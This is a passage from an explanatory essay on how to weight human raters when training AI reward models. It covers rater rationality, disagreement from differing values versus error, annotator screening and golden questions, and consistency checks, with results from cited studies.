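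Cost is another reason to ask a less reliable rater. In the vaccine case study, Freedman and colleagues estimated that a symptom survey costs $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a PCR test $62. At a gap of 1, a PCR result carries about 14 times as much information as a survey but costs 52 times as much. Active selection identified the best vaccine with relatively few tests. A baseline that never tested anyone earned slightly more reward during the trial but didn't identify the best vaccine.

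### What happens if beta is wrong?

Because choices reveal only beta times the gap, the system needs the correct beta to estimate the gap. If it uses a beta of 3 for a professor whose beta is 1, it will estimate a gap of 3 as a gap of 1 and recommend the wrong conference. More answers will only increase its confidence in that estimate.

A comparison with a known gap in value could expose this error. Benchmark papers are worth 4 more than theory papers to this student, so a professor with a beta of 1 would choose wrongly 1.8% of the time, and one with a beta of 3 almost never would.

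The mistakes also have to follow the Boltzmann pattern. If a rater's only mistakes came from answering 10% of questions at random, a system that assumed a beta of 1 would estimate every gap at about 2.9.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some two-option problems, a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities identify it completely. This result assumes the exact probabilities are known, and an analyst could learn them only from a very large number of choices.

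They found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only when the reward for speed was high. A system that knew this second driver planned three steps ahead gained about half the information needed to identify the reward function, but it gained almost none from the first driver.

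But when the system treated people's systematic biases as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Knowing the type of bias was often enough for the system to do much better, even if it misjudged how strong the bias was.

Liu, Shi and Sun tested a milder problem. In a simulation where the true betas ranged from 0 to 2, they chose raters and comparisons using betas that were overestimated by random amounts of up to 3, and the results remained stable. They didn't test underestimates. The errors also affected only the choice of raters and comparisons, so the test doesn't show that a system can safely interpret the answers with the wrong betas.

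### Asking a harder question instead

A highly rational rater provides little information about a large gap between two options because the question is too easy. The developer can ask a harder question instead of finding a worse rater. When two options are almost equally good, *p(1 − p)* is close to ¼, so the information per answer is about *β²/4* and keeps growing with *β*.

In the restaurant example, the system could ask a rater to compare a cleaner restaurant with a spicier one. A perfect rater's answer would rule out every ratio of the two weights above or below some value. Ten well-chosen comparisons could narrow the range of possible ratios to about a thousandth of its original width. Barnett et al. and Freedman et al. both used random comparisons to isolate the effect of choosing the rater. The advantage of less rational raters may therefore be much smaller for a developer who can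 also choose the comparisons.

Liu, Shi and Sun simulated 20 raters and 10,000 possible comparisons, from which the system could choose 1,000. The average error in the estimated reward weights was 3.30 when it chose both at random, 2.16 when it chose only the raters, 1.48 when it chose only the comparisons, and 1.25 when it chose both. Choosing the comparisons helped more than choosing the raters.

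Even the gain from choosing raters probably came mostly from finding the more rational ones. No gap in this simulation could exceed about 1.6, and every beta was below 2, so beta times the gap rarely reached 2.4. When that product is below 2.4, the rater with the highest beta is also the most informative.

Response times can also help reveal large gaps. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports that combining choices with response times improves estimates of people's preferences, especially strong ones. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that response times can reveal the strength of a preference, but cautions that the relationship is complex. If this relationship holds for annotators, a developer could learn about a gap from how quickly a careful rater answers, without needing the rater to make mistakes.

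### When expertise depends on the question

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Barnett and colleagues. They trained simulated machines on two tasks, balancing a pole and walking, using feedback from four simulated raters. Each rater was an expert on some comparisons and close to guessing on others. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with standard deviations:

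| Choice of rater | Choice of comparisons | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reward models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Reward models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Similar behaviours | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the most expert rater clearly helped with walking. The improvement in balancing was large too, but with only five runs it was less than twice its standard error. The researchers also favoured comparisons between similar behaviours because no rater was an expert on comparisons that crossed specialities. Used on its own, this preference made balancing worse, possibly because many comparisons between similar behaviours were uninformative.

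The two studies are compatible because they tested different alternatives to the most rational rater. Daniels-Koch and Freedman compared that rater with a random one, who might know almost nothing about the question, and didn't test a rule that picks the most informative rater. Their highest possible beta was 1, so even the chosen experts could make mistakes on close comparisons. Their learning algorithm also treated all feedback alike, whereas Barnett and colleagues' system used each rater's beta to interpret the answers. A careless rater's errors are more likely to distort what an algorithm learns if it doesn't account for differences between raters.

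Daniels-Koch and Freedman also gave the selection rule every rater's true beta for every comparison. They acknowledge that this would be impossible with real people, whose expertise the developer would have to estimate.

Liu, Shi and Sun tried to do this with the PRISM data. They divided annotators into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, then estimated a beta for each combination of group and topic. To fix the scale, they set every group's beta to 1 on the first topic, which assumes that all the groups are equally rational on that topic.

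They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of two to four chatbot answers, and averaged the human scores of the answers it picked. When the system chose both raters and comparisons, the average was 69.7 or 69.8, depending on how many comparisons it selected at a time. With random selection, the average was 68.7 in the first case and 69.3 in the second. Choosing only the raters raised the first average to 69.3 but lowered the second to 69.1.

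## What if raters disagree because their values differ?

Inferred weights assume that all the raters are trying to report the same thing. If they want different things, a rater with unusual values looks the same as one who makes mistakes. Suppose 100 people compare short and detailed chatbot answers. Seventy always choose the short answer, 30 always choose the detailed one, and everyone's choices perfectly reflect what they want. An analyst who assumes a single true reward could reach any of these conclusions:

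| Assumption about beta | How the 30 raters look | Effect of their votes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same beta | Like everyone else, right 70% of the time | They reduce the estimated lead of short answers |
| Each rater has a beta of zero or more | Random, with a beta of 0 | None |
| Each rater has a beta, which can be negative | Reliably wrong | They count in favour of short answers |

The Dawid–Skene model would also treat the 30 as reliably wrong. When Liu, Li and colleagues reversed some annotators' votes about chatbots, those annotators could be identified by their negative betas. Annotators who sincerely held a minority view would be indistinguishable from the ones whose votes were reversed.

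The damage can spread to questions on which everyone has the same values. Suppose the 100 raters judge 50 pairs that differ only in length and 50 in which one answer contains a factual error that everyone notices. The 30 agree with the majority on half the pairs, so their estimated accuracy is 50% and their log-odds weight is zero. The analyst would then ignore their correct judgments on factual questions too.

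Freedman and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all raters share the same values and differ only in rationality and cost. They leave disagreements about values to social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences.

### Random mistakes or a stable split?

If the analyst doesn't know who made each choice, the 70–30 split could also come from 100 identical raters who each pick the short answer 70% of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two options reveal only the average preference. An even split could mean that every rater has a weak preference that changes from moment to moment, that half the raters firmly prefer each option, or that nobody has a preference but the form forced them to choose. More data of the same kind can't distinguish these cases.

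Asking the same person twice can separate random variation from stable disagreement:

*P(two raters disagree) − P(one rater gives two different answers) = τ/2*

Here τ is the variance between raters in their average answer, with one option coded as 1 and the other as −1. In the example, two randomly chosen raters disagree 42% of the time, but nobody contradicts themselves, so τ is 0.84. If each rater instead chose the short answer at random with probability 70%, raters would contradict themselves as often as they disagreed with each other, 42% of the time, and τ would be zero.

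The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, apart from the rater's lasting tendencies, so someone who remembers their first answer will look more consistent than they are. Saravanan and colleagues also stress that stable disagreement needn't reflect different values, because two people may consistently interpret the instructions differently.

### Different values or consistent mistakes?

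Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour isn't enough to separate what they want from how well they choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

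A rater who always picks the detailed answer might therefore want detail and choose well, want brevity and always choose badly, or want neither and click on the longer text out of habit. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which is true, because reversing both the reward and the planner turns the first explanation into the second and adds almost nothing to its length. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that some absurd explanations, such as one that gives the person a reward for doing whatever they happen to do, are about as simple as any explanation can be.

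These proofs assume the analyst knows the person's behaviour perfectly and that the person always acts the same way in the same situation. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program for it, in a language where operations such as reversing a sign are easy to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones, but present this as a conjecture.

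They conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. One such assumption, that people usually choose what they want, is enough to reject the idea that the 30 raters secretly prefer short answers. The 30 look unreliable only if the analyst also assumes that everyone wants the same thing, which is much harder to defend for a matter of taste such as length.

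Asking raters to explain their choices can help in practice, but the theorem still applies because explanations are behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

### What one reward model learns from a mixed group

The usual practice of training one reward model on everyone's choices can also distort the result when values differ.

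Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Boltzmann model can't represent every mixture of Boltzmann-rational raters. Adding a medium-length answer to the example shows why. If 70 raters always prefer the shorter answer and 30 always prefer the longer one, then short beats medium, medium beats long, and short beats long, each 70% of the time. A Boltzmann model that matches the first two results has to multiply their odds, which predicts that short beats long 84% of the time, so no single set of rewards fits all three results.

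Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out how the reward model ranks options in such cases. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, including raters' identities, values and lapses of judgment. With unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give every option any score, standard training ranks options by their Borda count, which is equivalent to a well-known voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option.

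Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this ranking matches the ranking by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Random lapses may roughly satisfy this condition, but value differences often won't, because some options are much more divisive than others.

In one example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families. These users slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, even though the information matters a great deal to the low-income minority.

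Shirali and colleagues give a similar example in which 90% of people value answer A at 0.5 and answer B at 1. The other 10% also value A at 0.5, but find B offensive and value it at −10. The average reward is 0.5 for A and −0.1 for B, but B wins 56% of comparisons.

Fitting separate betas would reverse this result. The majority's preference is so weak that they choose B only 62% of the time, while the offended minority almost always choose A. If no beta can be negative, the model fits these choices best by treating A as better and the majority as guessing. Inferred weights are therefore highest for the raters who choose most consistently, and those raters may be a minority.

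This isn't clearly fairer, because choices reveal only the product of beta and the reward gap. Someone who always rejects B may find it deeply offensive, or may dislike it slightly and choose very carefully. Averaging rewards estimated this way gives careful people more influence, even if everyone nominally has equal weight.

Shirali and colleagues still defend the average reward as the goal when one chatbot has to serve everyone. Comparisons can't reveal whether all of one person's rewards are higher by some constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards ranks the options the same way whatever that constant is. This rules out, for example, choosing the option that is best for the worst-off group. The theorem allows unequal weights, but the researchers think these need a strong justification. They mention giving disadvantaged people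 more influence as one possible reason.

Comparisons alone generally aren't enough to learn the average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds even with unlimited data when people always choose what they value more. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who sometimes make mistakes, provided the analyst doesn't know who made each choice.

Knowing which choices came from the same person helps, because the analyst can then estimate how much a reward gap varies between people. Shirali and colleagues also tested a method that collects labels from every group and trains a reward model only on those where all the groups agree. In a simulation with three groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length text, the model matched the average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous labels. However, the method discards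 every case where the groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any method in a broad class that trains the chatbot directly on preferences must also discard those cases to be sure of finding the right answer.

Another approach is to model the disagreement, which doesn't require deciding which raters to trust. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each chatbot response instead of a single score. Their data combined judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, without labels to show which was which. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Ranking responses by the bottom of their estimated range reduced this to 13.4%, with only slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness (66.2% against 68.2%).

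### What are the annotators there to do?

Whether raters should have equal weights depends partly on why the developer is asking them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority. Evidence can be about facts or about a community's views, which call for different weights. The table uses Coyne's examples and adds the weights that seem to follow:

| Role | Example | Suitable weights |
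|---|---|---|
| Extension: apply the designers' judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Skill |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to quote this song lyric? | Representative of the community |
| Authority: decide on the public's behalf | Should the chatbot take a stance on a political controversy? | Equal votes in a representative group |

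The best argument for extension is that the company remains clearly responsible for its product. The company also has a legitimate interest in how its chatbot speaks. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, and said openly that they were training it on their own preferences. They generally rejected applicants for rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Designers who took this approach and wanted detailed answers could rely on the 30 raters and ignore the 70. The obvious objection is that this lets a few people control a product that affects many others.

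Treating annotators as evidence makes the most sense when a question has a correct answer. A pharmacist is more likely than a random volunteer to spot a dangerous dose, and it would be irrational to ignore that. Nitzan and Paroush's log-odds weights apply directly to such questions. But if the question is what a community finds offensive, an unusual opinion is part of the answer. Coyne recommends recording the share of people who hold each view rather than only the majority's verdict.

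A group of raters most plausibly has authority when reasonable people keep disagreeing and no fact can settle the matter. A fair procedure can then give the losing side a reason to accept the result. But Coyne argues that an individual annotator has no such authority. The group has to be randomly chosen or representative, and the developer has to agree to respect its decisions. Giving equal weight to whichever workers happened to sign up doesn't meet these conditions.

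Representative weights can correct the balance between groups. Suppose users are evenly divided between short and detailed answers, but 70% of raters prefer short ones. Each rater who prefers short answers should then get a weight of 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71, and each of the others 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67, which makes the weighted vote a tie. These weights depend on each group's share of users and raters, not on anyone's reliability.

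### Value judgments can also contain mistakes

The strongest objection to equal weights is that a rater's choice can come from a mistake or a lack of effort. A rater might choose a detailed medical answer because they like detail, without noticing that it gives the wrong dose. Another might click at random to finish sooner. We can respect raters' values equally and still treat these choices as less informative than careful ones.

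Coyne suggests having raters judge each aspect of an answer separately. A developer could ask whether the dose is correct and weight those replies by skill, then ask which style people prefer and count those replies equally. A rater's poor record on medication would no longer reduce their influence on style, and their taste for detail wouldn't make them seem worse at checking doses. The developer would still have to decide how much correctness and style should each matter, which is partly a value judgment.

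One person can also contribute both knowledge and authority. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts carry weight because jurors are chosen at random and because they tend to find the truth when they deliberate.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the more basic objection that some responses don't express a preference. Political scientists have long known that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. Others form an opinion on the spot, one that depends on how the question is worded. Ghafouri and colleagues think both are especially likely when annotators judge unfamiliar moral or political questions. A developer needs some evidence that such answers are meaningful before deciding how to weight them.

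### How much real disagreement is error?

Annotation error seems to explain only a minority of the disagreement in two common preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites research that found disagreement in over 30% of their examples and attributed fewer than 25% of those cases purely to error. Huang, Zong and colleagues tested reliability weights based on the Dawid–Skene model on the same datasets, so their method may have treated many legitimate differences as mistakes.

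Some of the remaining cases have causes other than differing values. Saravanan and colleagues note that disagreement in preference data often comes from vague tasks, differences in response style, or chatbots refusing to answer. Collecting more ratings may not remove the disagreement, either. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study that found persistent disagreement even about whether one sentence follows from another, which depends much less on personal taste.

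Ghafouri and colleagues found that individual annotators are often inconsistent too. They compared scores that the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from 75 countries. In about 20% of the 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

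They also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. The overall figure is 20%, and the two are hard to reconcile unless a few people contributed many consistent pairs and most contributed very few. The 56% is therefore a poor guide to how often people contradict themselves.

Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. When two requests meant the same thing, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another. But these percentages come from only three pairs of requests, so they may not apply to harm ratings in general.

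Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for the causes of 44 inconsistencies in PRISM in which a person's scores for identical responses differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as cases where the person had no real preference, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as problems with the task, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected only cases with differences this large, the breakdown doesn't show how common each type is among all ratings.

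These findings don't contradict the low estimate of annotation error. A person can hesitate between two good answers without misreading either. Scores can also vary more than choices do. Someone who rates two answers at 80 and 60 one day and at 60 and 40 the next still prefers the same answer.

### Do reliability scores penalise some groups?

Scores based on agreement can penalise a minority even when its members are careful. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, with five annotations per question. As the groups disagreed on more questions, majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model and three similar methods became less accurate about the minority's views but remained accurate about the majority's.

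The minority is easily outvoted. If nobody makes mistakes and five annotators are chosen at random, the minority will have at least three of the five votes on only about 6% of the questions that divide the groups.

Ivey and colleagues' method, NUTMEG, estimates a separate correct answer for each group while also estimating how careful each annotator is. Its carefulness estimates correlated with the simulated annotators' true carefulness at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an established method that assumes one correct answer for everyone. They warn that without such a correction, a developer could mistake good annotators who disagree for bad ones.

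NUTMEG needs enough annotations from each group. With five annotations per question, it identified the minority's views with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of annotators. With a minority of 10%, it would have needed more than 15 annotations per question to do as well.

To test NUTMEG on real data, Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by gender, age, race or education and trained models to predict each group's judgments. NUTMEG improved the predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Demographic groups may be too crude for some tasks, since people of the same age or gender can have very different values.

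Some evidence suggests that reliability estimates differ between groups of real annotators. For example, Liu, Lu and Sun found differences by age in PRISM, but their method assumes shared values, so it can't separate differences in care from differences in taste. Ivey and colleagues also cite research in which conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. If most of the other annotators weren't conservative, a score based on agreement would partly measure political views.

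Scoring people on whether they agree with themselves seems less likely to have this problem. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of harm ratings, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. They caution that small effects are still possible.

Even so, selecting consistent annotators can change the result. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on the 100-point scale, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards leniency among inconsistent annotators.

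Carelessness alone could produce the same pattern. Someone who picks scores at random will average about 50, so if careful people give these requests an average of 75, careless people will look more lenient whatever their values are. In that case, removing them would make the ratings more accurate. But if some of the inconsistent annotators really are more tolerant, removing them also removes a point of view, and you can't tell from the ratings alone which is happening.

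## What can serve as a track record for people who rate AI outputs?

An annotator with unusual tastes and one who clicks at random can look the same in the ratings, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart. Forecasts can be checked against outcomes when events resolve, but developers have to create the evidence for people who rate AI outputs. They have used it mainly for screening, or deciding who may rate at all.

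### Screening gives some people a weight of zero

A screening test gives equal weight to everyone who passes and no weight to everyone who fails. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening for InstructGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked AI outputs and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, using the 75% threshold mentioned earlier, and generally wanted a grade of 6 out of 7 for the replies. They also asked which cultural groups' sensitivities each applicant could judge, and made the final choice subjectively.

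The roughly 40 raters OpenAI hired through a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time and had similar preferences among OpenAI's models. Screening therefore didn't make the raters more uniform. It may still have helped with sensitive content, its main purpose, but only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model involved such content.

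Later projects still screen raters with a test. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset of harmful steps in AI reasoning, tested 12 candidates on its labelling scheme and kept the eight who scored above 60%. The eight agreed well, with a kappa of 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). No one has reported how well the four rejected candidates would have done. The final labels came from a majority vote among the accepted raters, so each of them had a weight of one and the rejected candidates had a weight of zero.

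*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a much larger operation, with 3,603 annotators in five countries. Each person began with ten training tasks. About 9% of these tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. The researchers removed anyone who failed two, but if the tests were spread evenly, each person got only about one during training. Auditors also graded people's written reasons for their choices, and the team removed more than 350 people for failing several checks. The team could also remove people suspected of using AI to write their reasons.

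Outsiders know less about the annotators behind the leading chatbots. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most explained how the companies collected preferences, but few detailed how they selected and trained annotators.

A short screening test lets many weaker raters through. Suppose half the applicants are 80% accurate and half are 70% accurate, and the pass mark is 15 out of 20. About 80% of the better applicants pass, but so do 42% of the weaker ones. Average accuracy rises only from 75% among all applicants to 76.6% among those who pass.

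### Test items with an agreed answer

A test item, or golden question, is a comparison that has an answer almost everyone accepts and is hidden among the ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* argues that such items need a clear answer and the same format as the rest. If people split evenly on a question, a careful rater's answers can't be told apart from random guesses. If test items look unusual, raters may pay attention only to them.

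To find clear items with little effort, the researchers scored each pair with an existing reward model and kept the pairs it was most certain about. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded label for over 90% of the pairs in its most certain tenth. Experts should then check the selected pairs, because if earlier annotators shared a mistake and the reward model learned it, the wrong answer would look clear too.

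The researchers tried this with 90 online workers, who each made nine comparisons, judging which of two responses was safer. Two of the nine were test items, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half the workers, the test items looked like all the others. The rest saw the same items with an added line telling them which response to select.

| Type of test item | Accuracy on the other seven questions, both tests right | Accuracy, at least one test wrong |
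|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Openly labelled | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Disguised test items separated the two groups by 11 percentage points, and labelled ones by 7. With so few workers and questions, that four-point difference has a standard error of at least five points, so the experiment is better evidence for using test items than for disguising them.

The workers who failed a disguised test were still right 81% of the time. If we treat the group averages as individual accuracies, the log-odds rule gives each of them about 60% of the weight of a worker who passed. Excluding them makes sense only if the developer can buy the same ratings from more accurate workers.

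### How annotators can game the tests

Annotators can work out which items are tests by comparing the items they were given. Suppose 10,000 ordinary comparisons go to four people each, and every annotator gets 180 of them plus the same 20 test items. Two annotators will typically share about 22 items, 20 of them tests. If each person instead gets 20 test items drawn at random from a pool of 400, two annotators will share about one test and two or three ordinary comparisons, so the overlap reveals little about which items are tests. The golden-questions study also warns that a small set is vulnerable to attack, and recommends a few tens to a hundred items.

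An annotator who can't spot the tests can still do just enough work to pass, and a longer test makes it safer to aim slightly above the cutoff. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two payment schemes with an ideal in which the company sees everyone's effort directly. With a pass-or-fail bonus, the loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of checked items. With pay that rises steadily with the score, it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Going from 100 to 400 items would cut the loss to about 44% of its original size under the first scheme and 25% under the second. The model assumes that annotators calculate their own interest exactly, but the result is a reason to avoid sharp cutoffs.

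### Agreement with developers or experts

When no answer is obvious, a developer can compare an annotator's choices with its own labels or an expert's to measure how well the annotator reproduces their judgment. Coyne considers this a natural check when annotators are supposed to extend the designers' views. Agreement among annotators also makes sense as a check on factual questions, but not when the aim is to record a community's range of opinion.

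The developers disagree among themselves, which limits what this check can show. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. That is slightly less than the 75% they wanted from InstructGPT applicants, though the tasks differed. The standard can also change. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first while producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so agreement under the first instructions may not predict agreement under the second.

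Liu, Wang and colleagues work out how much an expert's label reveals. In their model, an annotator pays attention to a share *η* of questions and guesses on the rest. An attentive annotator prefers the first answer with probability *p*, and the expert does so with probability *pₑ*. The two then agree with probability

*½ + 2η(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)*

On close questions, both brackets are near zero and attention hardly matters. The next table applies the model to two annotators, one fully attentive and one who guesses on a fifth of the questions. The last column shows the number of checks per person needed for the gap between them to reach twice its standard error.

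| Answer compared with | Agreement, attentive annotator | Agreement, annotator who guesses on a fifth | Checks needed per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's choice, pairs that split people 70–30 | 58.0% | 56.4% | about 7,600 |
| Expert's choice, pairs that split people 95–5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 140 |
| Annotator's own earlier choice | 95.0% | 86.0% | about 80 |

Real datasets mix close and clear comparisons. On three of them, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 items per annotator, even with an ideal test that used the true preference probabilities. On a fourth, where most preferences were clear, far fewer would be enough. They point out that a company able to pay for several hundred expert checks per annotator each week could have the experts do the annotation instead, though it would then have to assess the experts.

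Experts can be inconsistent too. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report, warns that inconsistent expert annotations make gold labels unreliable. It recommends that experts label independently before discussing anything, then revisit only selected disagreements. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), PhD students reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the project discarded 15% of its samples because the annotators couldn't agree on them.

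*Play Favorites* (2025) allowed for disagreement by collecting three expert ratings per item and accepting any rating from the lowest to the highest. This is fairer to annotators, but it makes the test easiest on the items where experts disagree most. If the experts give 2, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, an annotator choosing at random passes 80% of the time.

### Tasks whose results someone checks later

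Most human feedback concerns open-ended replies, but mathematics and code usually have objective answers, as Huang and colleagues note. A developer could therefore ask annotators which of two programs is better, run both through hidden tests, and record whether each annotator chose the one that worked.

Running the tests takes little effort once someone has written them, but a comparison is informative only if exactly one of the two programs passes. If each program independently passes with probability *q*, that happens with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 50% when *q* is 0.5 and 18% when it is 0.9. Collecting 150 scored choices would therefore take about 300 comparisons when *q* is 0.5 and over 800 when it is 0.9, so this record takes longer to build as AI models improve. The tests may also miss poor readability or a security hole that a good annotator noticed. This record is also easiest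 to get on tasks where human raters are least needed, because a developer who has a reliable test can train the AI directly on its results.

Annotators could also build a record by forecasting events, but many temporary annotators would leave before the outcomes were known. Even in the Good Judgment Project, past forecasting accuracy only modestly predicted later forecasting accuracy, and judging chatbot replies is a different task from forecasting.

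### Does the rater give the same answer twice?

Asking people the same question again requires no answer key. It also takes the fewest checks in the table above, because an attentive person should usually agree with their own earlier choice even when the public is divided. The table assumes that the attentive annotator still contradicts themselves 5% of the time. The drawback of repeating questions is that the second judgment adds little new information about preferences.

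Ghafouri and colleagues propose four measures of consistency, each of which changes a different feature of the question:

| Measure | What changes | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Only the time | The person has no real preference |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | The person forms a preference on the spot |
| Order | Which answer comes first | The person takes shortcuts |
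| Cross-item | The question, but not the value at stake | The person has no settled position |

The first three scores are each the share of repeated questions that the annotator answers the same way. On a 100-point scale, answers within about 15 points can count as the same. The fourth score is a correlation between the annotator's answers to related questions. A developer could average the four scores or take the lowest, then multiply the annotator's influence on the reward model by the result. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this would produce a better reward model.

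The choice between the average and the lowest score matters. For example, a rater who always clicks the first answer has a perfect temporal score and an order score of zero, so the average is 0.5 and the lowest is zero.

A rater can be consistent without being accurate, however. If mistakes are independent, a rater who is right 80% of the time gives the same answer twice 68% of the time, and so does one who is right 20% of the time. Mistakes that a rater repeats are even harder to detect. A rater who always picks the longer answer passes every temporal, framing and order check, and anyone who wants a high score can adopt that rule.

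These checks also don't detect when annotators interpret the instructions differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both may apply their reading faithfully. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for this, such as interviewing annotators about how they understood the question.

### Does skill on easy items carry over to hard ones?

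All these records come from questions that a developer can check, but the weights matter most on questions that it can't. If raters fitted the Boltzmann model, weights learned on easy questions would also suit hard ones, because each rater's beta would stay the same. But the weights won't carry over if people get hard questions wrong because they lack knowledge. For example, a careful annotator with no medical training can pass every attention test and still miss a dangerous dose.

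A direct test would score the same people on easy items and on hard ones with trustworthy expert answers, then compare the two rankings. The golden-questions experiment doesn't do this, because its seven ordinary questions also had fairly clear answers. Some studies compare ordinary annotators with experts on the same difficult items. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) covers empathy, *What Users Cannot See* (2026) covers three qualities of emotional support from AI, and *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) covers summaries. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowd workers with the original human coders of texts from 14 papers.

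| Task | Ordinary annotators' agreement with experts or original coders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Median kappa 0.33 (range 0.10 to 0.63) | – |
| Emotional support | Kappa 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41 | Two experts with each other: 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |
| Consistency of summaries | Alpha −0.35 | An AI judge, Gemma 3, with experts: 0.65 |
| Coding texts | Average alpha 0.199 | AI models with original coders: 0.329 |

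Ordinary annotators and experts often differ systematically in how they judge these things. In the empathy study, the crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 measures. Adding more people from the same crowd wouldn't remove that gap, and weighting them by agreement with one another could widen it.

A negative alpha can arise when two groups use different parts of the rating scale, even if they rank the summaries similarly. The emotional-support study uses group averages for lay raters but compares individual experts with each other, which makes the lay raters look better. The experts agreed so little on the third quality, whether a response endorses what the user said, that their labels would make a poor answer key for judging other raters.

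Attention checks aren't an adequate substitute for a track record either. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) included them in a study where 468 online workers rated AI responses, but the average alpha between one worker and the mean of the others was only 0.320. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that people who passed attention checks still gave inconsistent ratings.

These comparisons show that a crowd can pass basic checks and still be far from expert judgment. They don't show that test scores are useless on hard questions, because they don't follow individual workers from easy items to hard ones. The workers who do best on easy items might also come closest to the experts on hard ones.

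### How many test items does a useful record take?

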